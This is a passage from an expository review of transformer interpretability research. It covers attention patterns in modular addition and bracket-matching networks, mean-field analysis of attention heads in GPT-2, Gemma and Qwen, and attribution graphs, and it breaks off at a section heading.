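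After several tries, training at a width of 1,024 produced a Pizza network even with fully ordinary attention. Its gradient symmetry was 99.5% and its distance irrelevance was 0.156. So attention that can respond to the input may still contribute little by doing so.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed their numbers on nearly perfect circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those methods to future work.

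### Is the MLP layer easier to read?

Model A's routing is simple to describe, but it gives almost no information about what the network computes. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) replaced learned attention with uniform attention in networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113. This worked for both addition and multiplication, so the attention pattern doesn't even show which operation a network performs.

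Uniform attention also made these tasks easier to learn. Networks with ordinary attention typically memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the delay lasted around 10,000 passes through the training data. Yildirim found no delay with uniform attention, and suggests that flexible routing helps a network memorise particular pairs. Addition and multiplication suit a uniform pattern because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The sum of the two vectors would not be enough for subtraction, because it is the same for a − b and b − a.

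The remaining question is how the MLP layer doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues used absolute values to show that a few neurons could do it, but trained networks use many more. Yip and colleagues found that in these networks, a neuron that responds most strongly to midpoints in direction φ raises the scores of answers near 2φ. The table shows five invented neurons responding to the midpoint of 8 and 6, which lies at 210 degrees.

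| Direction the neuron responds to most | Activity | Direction of the answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 150° | 0.43 | 300° (the number 10) |
| 180° | 0.75 | 0° (the number 0) |
| 210° | 0.87 | 60° (the number 2) |
| 240° | 0.75 | 120° (the number 4) |
| 270° | 0.43 | 180° (the number 6) |

The neurons on either side of 210 degrees pull equally in both directions, so their combined effect points to 60 degrees, and 2 gets the highest score. With many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum approaches an integral. Writing s for half the sum of the two angles,

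∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wc − 2s)

where φ runs once around the circle. Since 2s = w(a + b), the right-hand side is the Clock score, and the midpoint's distance from the centre multiplies it to give the Pizza score.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also used the integral to prove a limit on the error without running the network on every pair, but that limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. The explanation fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks they trained, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in all neurons.

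I think constant attention makes the network easier to interpret for this task. Model B has an MLP layer of the same size, and an analyst would also have to explain how its attention weights change with the numbers. In Model A, the MLP layer's input is a simple sum, which made it possible to find the integral. But the explanation came from studying hundreds of neurons, and nothing in the attention pattern suggested it.

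### One algorithm or two?

The contrast between Clock and Pizza suggests that ordinary attention does the multiplication in Model B, and that fixing the attention pattern moves this step into the MLP layer. The MLP layer must do the multiplication in Model A, because no other part of the model can. Attention's role in Model B is less certain, because Nanda and colleagues described the products in their network as the joint work of attention and the MLP layer. Two of the four heads approximately computed products, while the other two mainly made the number vectors larger.

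McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12.

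This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on one circle. Circles with different spacings group the answers differently, and the correct answer is the one that fits best across all the circles. McCracken and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this slow growth in networks with constant attention, ordinary attention and no attention.

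This alone does not rule out different mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be different implementations of that algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the implementations are nearly the same too. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and examined the inputs to a group of neurons that used the same circle. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would reach the MLP layer as the same point, and these points would form a circle. If attention had only averaged the vectors, the points would fill a disc. In both models, the points filled a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

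To test more networks, they counted the holes in these shapes, since a circle has one and a disc has none. Over 100 training runs of each kind, the first layer mostly formed discs, whether attention was constant or ordinary. Networks that received the two vectors joined end to end, instead of added, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which shows that the method can detect a different geometry.

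A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention did receive a product of the two numbers' coordinates, so attention contributed what the paper describes as a weak non-linearity. The conflict with the earlier account may come partly from where each group measured. Nanda and colleagues found products in the neurons' activations, after ReLU, which creates products even from a plain sum, while the later work looked at the neurons' inputs.

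The two kinds of network still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures and found that neither perfectly separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. But they classify the difference in gradient symmetry between the two groups as very strong, based on a statistical test. They also used different training settings for the two kinds, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

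The geometric evidence favours a difference of degree between Clock and Pizza. In these networks, the MLP layer seems to perform most of the non-linear computation even when attention is free to respond to the input, so fixing the attention moved less computation than the two names suggest. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a similar split in a two-layer transformer that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. Its attention has to respond to the text to find the right numbers, but the addition happens afterwards, in the second layer's value and output matrices and its MLP.

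## Bracket matching, where the attention pattern does not reveal the algorithm

In the modular addition networks, constant and ordinary attention looked very different, although much of the computation was similar. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that a model can solve bracket matching even when a layer's attention pattern is close to random. Myopic methods examine one head or one weight matrix at a time rather than the whole network.

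### Brackets and the stack

A Dyck language consists of all strings in which every bracket has a correctly placed partner. With two types of bracket, "[()()]" belongs to the language but "[(])" does not, because the square bracket closes while the round one inside it is still open. In a bounded Dyck language, only a limited number of brackets can be open at once. The model reads a string from left to right and predicts which bracket can come next.

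A person would solve this with a stack, writing down each opening bracket and crossing off the latest one when it closes. The table follows "[()()]" with a limit of two open brackets.

| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| [ | [ | [ or ( or ] |
| ( | [ ( | ) |
| ) | [ | [ or ( or ] |
| ( | [ ( | ) |
| ) | [ | [ or ( or ] |
| ] | empty | [ or ( |

The stack and the possible next brackets are the same after the third bracket as after the first. Pairs that have already closed don't affect the prediction.

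### Why closed pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its depth in the nesting. The second layer's attention adds up the values of the brackets so far, multiplied by their weights, and later steps turn the total into a prediction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inserting closed pairs such as "()" into a string does not change what can come next.
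2. If each pair added even a small vector to the total, a thousand pairs would add a thousand times as much and eventually drown out the brackets that are still open.
3. A model that is correct at every length must therefore make the two halves of a pair cancel.

For a matching pair, this gives the balance condition:

exp(s_open) · v_open + exp(s_close) · v_close = 0

Here s is the attention score of each bracket and v is its value. Softmax also divides by the row total, but this only rescales the result, which normalisation can undo. Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly correct.

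The balance condition restricts attention very little. Each bracket's value is the same for every reading token, so the ratio between the weights on the two brackets must be the same too. The pair's total share of attention can be large or small, as long as the open brackets still get some.

In an invented example, the total consists of two numbers, one for each level of the stack. "[" adds 1 to the number for its level, "(" subtracts 1, and a closing bracket cancels its partner's change. After "[()", the first number should be positive and the second zero, because one square bracket is open with nothing open inside it.

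| Attention to [ | Attention to ( | Attention to ) | Total | Stack it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.33, 0) | [ |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.8, 0) | [ |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.1, 0) | [ |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.4, −0.2) | [ ( |

Only the last pattern gives the wrong stack. The other three give the later layers the same information, even though an analyst might describe them as three different algorithms: averaging the whole text, reading the outer bracket, and reading the pair that has just closed.

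Uniform attention can also compute the depth that the first layer has to supply. If opening brackets count as 1 and closing brackets as −1, the average over "[()(" is 0.5, and multiplying by the number of tokens, 4, gives a depth of 2. Wen and colleagues show that a transformer with uniform attention can solve the whole task, which is consistent with MixiT's success at balancing brackets with random fixed patterns. With fixed attention, the values and MLP layers do all the computation that depends on the text.

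This depends on the limit on depth. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) studies C-RASP, a simple programming language that moves information between tokens only by counting, which uniform attention can do. C-RASP programs can recognise Dyck languages with several types of bracket if depth is limited, but only one type if it is not. Counting each type separately is not enough, because "[(])" and "[()]" contain the same brackets. With a depth limit, a program can keep separate counts for each nesting level, as in the example above.

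### Different functions from the same random weights

Inspecting individual weights can also fail to reveal the algorithm. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be made to approximate any given, sufficiently smaller transformer just by setting some of its weights to zero.

Two researchers could therefore start with the same random network, delete different weights, and get one model that matches brackets and another that does something unrelated. The remaining weights in both models are random numbers that nobody adjusted for either task, so nobody can tell from their sizes what the models compute. The models differ in which weights remain and how they connect across layers, which is visible only in the network as a whole. Ordinary training does not produce models this way, so the proof shows that local inspection can fail but not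 how often it does.

### Patterns in trained models

To see which attention patterns training produces, Wen and colleagues trained the same models from different random seeds, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. For each pair of models, they added up the squared differences between the two models' attention patterns on the same string. This sum averaged 2.20 and 2.27 in two versions of the two-layer model, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

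Three-layer models show where the disagreement lies.

| Layer | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 |
| 3 | 24 to 26 |
| Random patterns | 3.33 |

The first layer's attention is close to uniform, so it barely differs between models. The later layers have no consistent pattern, and they differ between models by more than random patterns do. Random patterns are fairly diffuse, so the distance between them is small. If every possible row of weights is equally likely, two random rows over ten tokens have an average squared distance of about 0.16, compared with 2 for two rows that each put all their weight on a different token. The larger differences in the later layers therefore suggest that attention there is concentrated, but on different tokens in different models.

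Wen and colleagues also used the balance condition to improve training. They penalized models for changing a prediction when a block of matched brackets was added to the front of the string. Models trained with this penalty violated the balance condition less and were more accurate on strings much longer than those in training.

It is unclear whether better balance caused the improvement. The penalty directly trains a model to ignore extra closed brackets, which is much of what handling a longer string requires. In another test, on the beginnings of Dyck strings, how much a model violated the balance condition did not predict how well it handled longer ones. The penalty also does not favor simple attention patterns, since many patterns satisfy the condition.

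Transformers still have difficulty with strings longer than those they were trained on. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on one and two types of bracket with a maximum depth of 4, and the models solved the task at every length tested, up to 256. When the researchers instead trained models only on lengths up to 32, none of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding they tried stayed above 90% accuracy up to length 256. Trained models evidently don't satisfy the exact balance condition, which is necessary only for a model that works at every length.

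### Does the argument hold beyond these models?

The case against reading algorithms from attention patterns has three steps:

1. Many attention patterns can serve the same function.
2. Training picks among them almost arbitrarily.
3. A simple or uniform pattern is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm.

The most direct follow-up supports the claim that many attention patterns can serve the same function, but only for inputs like those in training. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to decide whether a string of round brackets was valid. Forcing every head to attend uniformly lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6% on strings like those in training.

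Those strings fit two rules that a model could apply: checking that the brackets are properly nested, or checking only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string "())(" separates the rules because it has two of each bracket but is not properly nested. On such strings, uniform attention changed the models' accuracy substantially.

Bracket matching is also unusually easy to do with fixed attention. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a family of lookup tasks of size m, a transformer with uniform attention needs a width that grows at least as fast as 2^m / (D(p + m)), where D is its depth and p is the number of bits it uses for each number. A single ordinary head needs a width proportional only to m. If m is 20, D is 4 and p is 16, then ignoring constant factors, the lower bound for uniform attention is about 7,300, while the width for the ordinary head is 20.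 In a lookup task of realistic size, at least some heads must attend differently depending on the input, so their patterns reveal more about the algorithm than those in bracket matching.

The claim that training picks almost arbitrarily is too strong for language models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of small GPT-like models from different seeds. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention patterns had the highest cosine similarity. In an eight-layer model, this similarity averaged about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers.

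A similarity of 0.70 is lower than it sounds, because two heads that both give 0.8 of their attention to the first token but the other 0.2 to different tokens already have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The middle layers therefore differ considerably between copies, and Bali and colleagues found that the differences grew with longer prompts. But training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads substantially more consistent, so how arbitrary the patterns are depends partly on the training method.

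Even a pattern that varies between models can be evidence about the algorithm. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Such positions occur only in badly nested strings. Models in which these heads appeared on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules disagree. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

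Heads that predicted which rule a model would apply did not always help the model apply it. When the researchers forced attention to be uniform, models with heads that consistently attended to nesting errors became worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with a more common type of head, which attends either to the errors or to the other positions depending on how the string ends, became better at it. An analyst who found this second type would have correctly predicted that the model applies the nesting rule, but would have been wrong to think the head helps it do so.

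An attention pattern is evidence for an algorithm if it is more common in models that use that algorithm than in models that don't. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could check this because they had hundreds of models and knew how each one behaved. An analyst with only one large language model can't make that comparison. If the first layer is close to uniform in every model, as Wen and colleagues found, an analyst can't use its pattern to tell models apart.

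### Whole circuits and causal tests

Wen and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from a single component, but they do not dispute analyses of whole circuits. Interventions, such as running a model with programs in place of its heads, provide another kind of evidence. Looking beyond one component can help, as with the balance condition, which comes from considering values and attention together.

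Causal methods don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested proposed algorithms by replacing internal activations with those from other inputs, and more than one algorithm perfectly predicted the effect on the output.

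XOR may exaggerate the problem because it has only four possible inputs on which to compare explanations. Méloux and colleagues also studied networks without attention. A bracket task has far more test strings, including some on which two proposed rules give different answers.

Real language models seem to match brackets with many components at once. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many attention heads and neurons make separate predictions. Some reliably promote the right bracket, while others promote wrong ones, and errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Increasing the contribution of the reliable components substantially improved the models' performance. An analyst who examined only one of these heads might therefore find a sound method in a model that still gets the answer wrong.

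## Measuring what average attention misses, from GPT-2 to Qwen-3

In bracket matching, a head's attention weights mean little without the values they multiply. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure how much the weights and the values each contribute when a head behaves unusually on a particular text. They estimate what the head would add to a token's vector if it behaved as it does on average, and compare this with what it actually adds.

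### Averaging by word instead of by position

Adler and colleagues average attention by token type. A token's type is its entry in the model's vocabulary, so all occurrences of "bank" have the same type. For each head, they calculate the average attention from tokens of one type to earlier tokens of another type, regardless of their position in the text, and call the resulting table a mean field.

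The mean field depends on the words in a text but not their order, unlike the positional patterns of Li and colleagues, which depend only on token positions.

A previous-token head shows how the mean field differs from a positional average. The head always puts all its attention on the token just before, so a positional average predicts its attention exactly. If "of" comes just before "the" in a quarter of cases, the head at "the" gives "of" an average attention of 0.25. The mean field uses such averages, so it spreads the attention over all the earlier words that often precede "the", wherever they are in the text. The head can therefore differ from its mean field on every text even though it always attends to the previous token.

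### Splitting a head's output into routing and values

To predict a head's output on a given text, Adler and colleagues use W(s, t), the average attention that a reading token of type s pays to each occurrence of type t. They rescale these averages so that the weights on the types in the text sum to one:

Â(s, t) = n(t) W(s, t) / Σᵤ n(u) W(s, u)

Here n(t) is the number of times t occurs in the text so far. The predicted output is Σ Â(s, t) μ(t), where μ(t) is the average value of type t. The predicted weights are typically 5% to 7% too low for ordinary words, but correcting this did not change the main results.

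If A(t) is the head's actual attention to type t and v(t) is the value it gets from t in this text, the difference between the actual and predicted outputs splits exactly into two terms:

difference = Σ (A(t) − Â(t)) v(t) + Σ Â(t) (v(t) − μ(t))

The routing term (left) is zero if the head attends exactly as predicted, and the value term (right) is zero if every value equals the average for its type.

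For example, suppose a head is reading at the second token of "river bank". Its average attention per occurrence is 0.02 for "river" and 0.06 for "bank", which normalize to predicted weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The average values are 8 for "river" and 4 for "bank", so the predicted output is 5. The table shows three things that might actually happen.

| | Weights on "river" and "bank" | Values | Output | Routing term | Value term |
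|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the values are unusual | 0.25, 0.75 | 8, 12 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the routing is unusual | 0.75, 0.25 | 8, 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are unusual | 0.75, 0.25 | 8, 12 | 9 | −2 | 6 |

In the top row, the routing is exactly average, but the output is more than twice the prediction. An earlier layer has recorded that this is a river bank, which changes the value at "bank" from 4 to 12.

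The bottom row shows a weakness of the split. Its two terms, −2 and 6, add up to the right total, but calculating the routing term with the average values and the value term with the actual weights would give 2 and 2, which is just as exact. When routing and values change together, the share assigned to each is partly a matter of convention.

Researchers can also change the two parts separately in a running model. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does this in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In one text, the model starts at the symbol C, with a link from C to D. In a second text, it starts at A, with links from A to B and from C to E, so the normal answer is B. When the researchers imposed only the first text's attention pattern on the second, the model read the link from C, which now led to E. One model answered E in 77.8% of cases and another did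 so in 71.1%. When the researchers instead copied the heads' whole output from the first text, the models answered D in 80.9% and 93.8% of cases.

### Predicting average vectors from fixed attention

Adler and colleagues also used the mean field to predict the average vector of each token type at every layer. They started with the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent types, added what each head would contribute with its average attention, applied the MLP once to each result, and repeated this at each layer. Once they had collected the attention averages, they needed no more text.

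The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual averages, computed after subtracting what all types have in common and then averaged over layers.

| Prediction based on | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention between types | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Each token alone, with no context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

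Qwen's 0.26 is partly due to a numerical instability in its first layer, and a correction raises the figure to 0.50. The attention averages carry over fairly well from one kind of text to another. Averages from books published before 1919 predicted GPT-2's vectors for modern web text with a similarity of 0.83.

These methods predict averages, so differences between texts cancel out. If "bank" appears near "river" in some texts and near "loan" in others, its average vector lies between the vectors for the two meanings. A method can predict that average well without predicting the vector for either meaning.

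Most of the error comes from the MLP layers. Applying an MLP layer to an average vector gives a different result from averaging the layer's outputs, and this difference lowers the similarity by about 0.02 to 0.03 in each layer in the three models. Each approximation in the attention step lowers it by at most about 0.005.

In Llama-3.2-3B, an extreme case, the mean field predicts the output of individual attention layers about as well as in the other models, with a similarity of 0.86, but the similarity averages only 0.50 when the prediction runs through the whole network. One early MLP layer multiplies the incoming error by 17, and about 25 of its 8,192 units account for nearly all of the non-linear growth. When a few non-linear units are this sensitive, a network can be hard to predict even if its attention is fixed.

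### Early in training, average attention is enough

In another experiment, Adler and colleagues replaced every head's output with the output predicted for the given text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They did this at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

Average attention could be estimated reliably only for frequent types, so it replaced the model's own attention only where the reading token was one of the 1,000 most frequent types, which make up 65% of positions. The model kept its own attention at all other positions.

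Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), although training had already lowered the loss by more than three nats. The difference in loss began to grow at about step 128 and widened through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. The timing was the same in all three models. This agrees with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which found that Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop abilities after the same number of training tokens.

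The limit of 1,000 types does not seem to explain the early result. Adler and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest model with 4,000 types, which cover 80% of positions, and the gap over the first 64 steps changed by no more than 0.001 nats. OLMo-2-7B, which differs in design and training data, also had a gap of only 0.003 nats at its earliest available checkpoint.

At this stage, the heads' attention barely depends on the word. By the end of training, a head's attention to different types varies by a factor of over 20. At the start, the factor is only about 1.5, which is what random weights produce, and the averages hardly change up to step 128. The early improvement must therefore come from the token vectors, the values and the MLP layers.

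This means the early result is probably not specific to the mean field. If attention is nearly even, averaging it by position gives almost the same pattern as averaging it by word, so a positional replacement would probably have worked too. Early in training, the model may not need attention much, since it can learn which words are common, and which often follow the current word, without using earlier tokens. In the one-layer model that *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) analyses, the residual stream supplies an average prediction of the next token early in training, and attention refines it. Removing attention at the same checkpoints would show how much it was contributing.

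Later in training, the replacement harms the model's performance more and more, while the average difference in direction between the real and predicted outputs levels off or shrinks. The size of a head's deviation therefore doesn't reliably show how much the model depends on that deviation. Some uses of context also develop well after induction heads form. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia-12B on artificial sequences that followed only word-pair statistics, and the model learned these statistics from the context only after training step 8,000.

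Between 10 and 100 billion training tokens, the loss with replaced attention stayed between 4.93 and 5.45 nats in the two larger Pythia models and OLMo. Their normal losses fell to 2.85, 2.65 and 2.41 over the same period. Adler and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the text limit how low the mean-field loss can go in any model, and that models improve by moving away from the mean field.

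### The cost of replacement on different kinds of text

Adler and colleagues then compared four kinds of prompt in fully trained models. Induction prompts contain random tokens that begin to repeat, so the model can copy the next one. Few-shot prompts give five examples of a task, such as "hot: cold", and then a new word. The other two kinds are ordinary web text and random tokens with no repetition. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, from replacing all attention with the mean field and from shuffling the context.

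| Prompt | GPT-2: replaced | GPT-2: shuffled | Gemma-2-2B: replaced | Gemma-2-2B: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Few-shot | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Natural text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

A rise of 2.36 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 11. The damage is far greater on induction and few-shot prompts, where the answer depends on finding something in the context.

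On natural text, the replacement raises the loss about as much as shuffling does. The mean field ignores word order, so much of the 2.36-nat increase may come from discarding that order, which a positional pattern would keep. The increase therefore doesn't estimate how much fixing every head's attention by position would raise the loss.

On random tokens, the replacement raises Gemma's loss by 2.00 nats, nearly as much as on natural text, even though the context contains nothing that helps predict the next token. Adler and colleagues describe the replacement as harmless on such text, but Gemma's result calls for more caution. Some of the damage in Gemma probably comes from giving later layers vectors unlike those they received in training, not from removing useful computation.

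Adler and colleagues measure deviation as one minus the cosine similarity between a head's real and predicted outputs, averaged over all heads. The next table divides this deviation into routing and value components.

| Prompt | GPT-2: routing | GPT-2: values | Gemma-2-2B: routing | Gemma-2-2B: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Few-shot | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
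| Natural text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Routing accounts for more of the deviation than values do on every kind of prompt. In both models, routing deviation is larger on random tokens than on natural text, and in Gemma it is also larger than on few-shot prompts. Random strings combine words that rarely occur together, so the averages poorly predict how a head will divide its attention. An unusual attention pattern may therefore be due only to the text.

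The value deviation is smallest on random tokens and largest on few-shot prompts. This fits the findings of *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), which come from interventions on the same Gemma model. The model's lower layers build a representation of each example that takes the preceding examples into account, and its higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. A head in a higher layer could therefore read the same positions in every few-shot prompt and still pass on information about a different task each time.

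The balance between routing and values also varies between models. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compared the two in a task where a model must track which items belong together. The difference between them had the same sign in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 but the opposite sign in Llama3.2. In Llama3.2, the difference nearly disappeared when the relevant words were at different positions, so the balance may not be fixed even for one model on one task.

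Adler and colleagues' measures distinguish between kinds of text much better than between individual prompts of the same kind. Once we know the kind of text, the deviation barely helps predict how much shuffling will hurt.

### Positional heads at both ends of the ranking

Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how far their outputs depart from the mean-field prediction. For this ranking, they averaged each head's output over all occurrences of a reading type before comparing it with the prediction, so errors on individual texts can cancel. Several previous-token heads rank near the bottom, because their average attention records which words tend to precede which. Three induction heads are in the top 20.

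Adler and colleagues suggest that in other lookup circuits too, the early heads behave uniformly across texts and the later ones depend on the text. The ranking supports this only roughly, since head 11 of layer 4, the clearest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, is not among the 15 heads with the lowest deviation.

Induction heads are mostly inactive on ordinary text, so they ranked in the bottom third of heads when Adler and colleagues measured deviation from average attention on individual natural texts. On repeated text, deviation rose by 0.48 to 0.64 for four heads that respond to repetition, more than for any other heads. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the 15 most predictable heads on web text were among the ten that departed furthest from their average attention on at least one few-shot task.

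Five heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 (counting from 0) are first, second, third, fifth and seventh in the ranking. Adler and colleagues call them position movers. They carry information about position and very little about the words. When the same word appears in different places, 90% to 99% of the variation in each head's output at that word lies in directions that encode position.

Three of the heads do this by attending mostly to the first token, whose value is always the same, and varying how much weight they put on it. If the first token's value is 10 and its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 as the text goes on, the head outputs 9, then 8, then 7. Later layers can use this output to tell roughly how far into the text the current token is. The current token's position explains between 91% and more than 99% of the variation in these heads' attention to the first token.

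The other two position movers attend to ordinary tokens, one mostly to the previous token and the other to tokens throughout the context. The paper's main text describes all five as moving the position of the token they attend to, but its more detailed analysis indicates that they write the position of the token they attend from, in directions that GPT-2's original position vectors hardly use.

Later heads make some use of this second position signal. When Adler and colleagues removed it from the five heads' outputs, the loss rose by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from other heads in layer 1. The loss rose most on tokens inside numbers, and the removal mainly changed the attention patterns of layer 2. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) had already found signs of a similar mechanism. Swapping how much attention different words gave to the first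 token impaired the heads that pick out an acronym's letters, especially the first letter.

Adler and colleagues found no such group in Gemma-2-2B, where RoPE keeps absolute position out of the values. In GPT-2, some of the heads that deviate most from the mean field have attention that closely follows position, because a baseline without positions cannot predict that pattern. A large deviation is therefore not evidence that a head's routing depends on the words.

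### What a fixed pattern leaves to the values

Suppose a head has exactly the same pattern on all texts of a given length, with a weight of aᵢ on the token at position i. If we compare its output on one text with its average output over many, the difference is

Σ aᵢ (vᵢ − v̄ᵢ)

where vᵢ is the value at position i in this text and v̄ᵢ is the average value there. With the head's own pattern as the baseline, the routing term is zero, and all the variation in the output comes from the values. Those can vary for two reasons:

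vᵢ − v̄ᵢ = (μ(xᵢ) − v̄ᵢ) + (vᵢ − μ(xᵢ))

The part μ(xᵢ) − v̄ᵢ depends only on the token xᵢ at position i, while vᵢ − μ(xᵢ) depends on what earlier layers have added to that token from its context. The larger this contextual part is, the less a head with a fixed pattern resembles a lookup table.

The contextual part probably grows with depth. Giving every dimension equal weight, Adler and colleagues found that token type explains about 90% of the variation in the vectors entering GPT-2's first layer, but only about 25% by the last layer. In Gemma-2-2B's deep layers, it explains about 15%. A previous-token pattern in an early layer should therefore explain more of a head's output than the same pattern in a late layer.

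A head's value matrix can still select the part of a vector that identifies the word. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) gave the last third of a model's attention layers both ordinary and context-free values, and let training set the weight on each. Training put much larger weights on the context-free values. The two kinds of value may differ in size, so the weights don't show exactly how much each contributes, but they suggest that late heads often benefit from information about the original word.

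In other heads, the contextual part seems to be decisive. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models answer questions about images that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads involved put about 0.2 more of their attention on the image when the model relied on it than when the model relied on general knowledge. The corresponding heads in PaliGemma were just as important to the answer, but the share of their attention on the image barely changed on average, staying between 0.5 and 0.9 in both cases. The paper attributes their effect to changes in the representations they read. The attention figures are totals for the whole image, so the heads could still have switched between parts of it. But if the paper is right, using stored attention patterns for the PaliGemma heads would change little, and an explanation of the answer would have to start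 with the earlier layers that altered the values.

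## Attention frozen for one prompt, and heads checked on all kinds of text, in Claude

An analyst can hold every attention pattern constant on one prompt and trace information through the rest of the network to find out how earlier layers altered a value. Ameisen and colleagues do this with attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features combine to produce a particular output. Holding attention constant lets them treat every head as if its routing were fixed, including heads whose attention changes completely on the next prompt.

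### Adding up effects on a single prompt

They build a graph in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every attention pattern and normalisation factor.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output stays the same.
3. Hold the recorded patterns and factors constant, which makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear.
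4. Calculate these effects and keep only the features and connections that influence the output most.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Part of the graph runs from features for "Digital" to features at the last token that promote a D in the right place. Attention heads carry this information, and each head contributes

effect = activity of the first feature × attention weight × connection strength

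The connection strength is how strongly the first feature's vector activates the second feature after passing through the head's value and output matrices. It depends only on the model's weights, apart from normalisation. The table uses invented numbers for two heads and two prompts of ten tokens.

| | Activity | Attention weight | Connection strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, acronym prompt | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
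| Head B, acronym prompt | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Head A, another prompt | 5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Head B, another prompt | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The total effect is 2.2 on the acronym prompt and 1.1 on the other. Both totals are exact, but neither graph shows why head A's attention weight fell from 0.6 to 0.05. Head B always spreads its attention evenly over the ten tokens, so there is no change in its weight to explain.

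### What a frozen pattern leaves out

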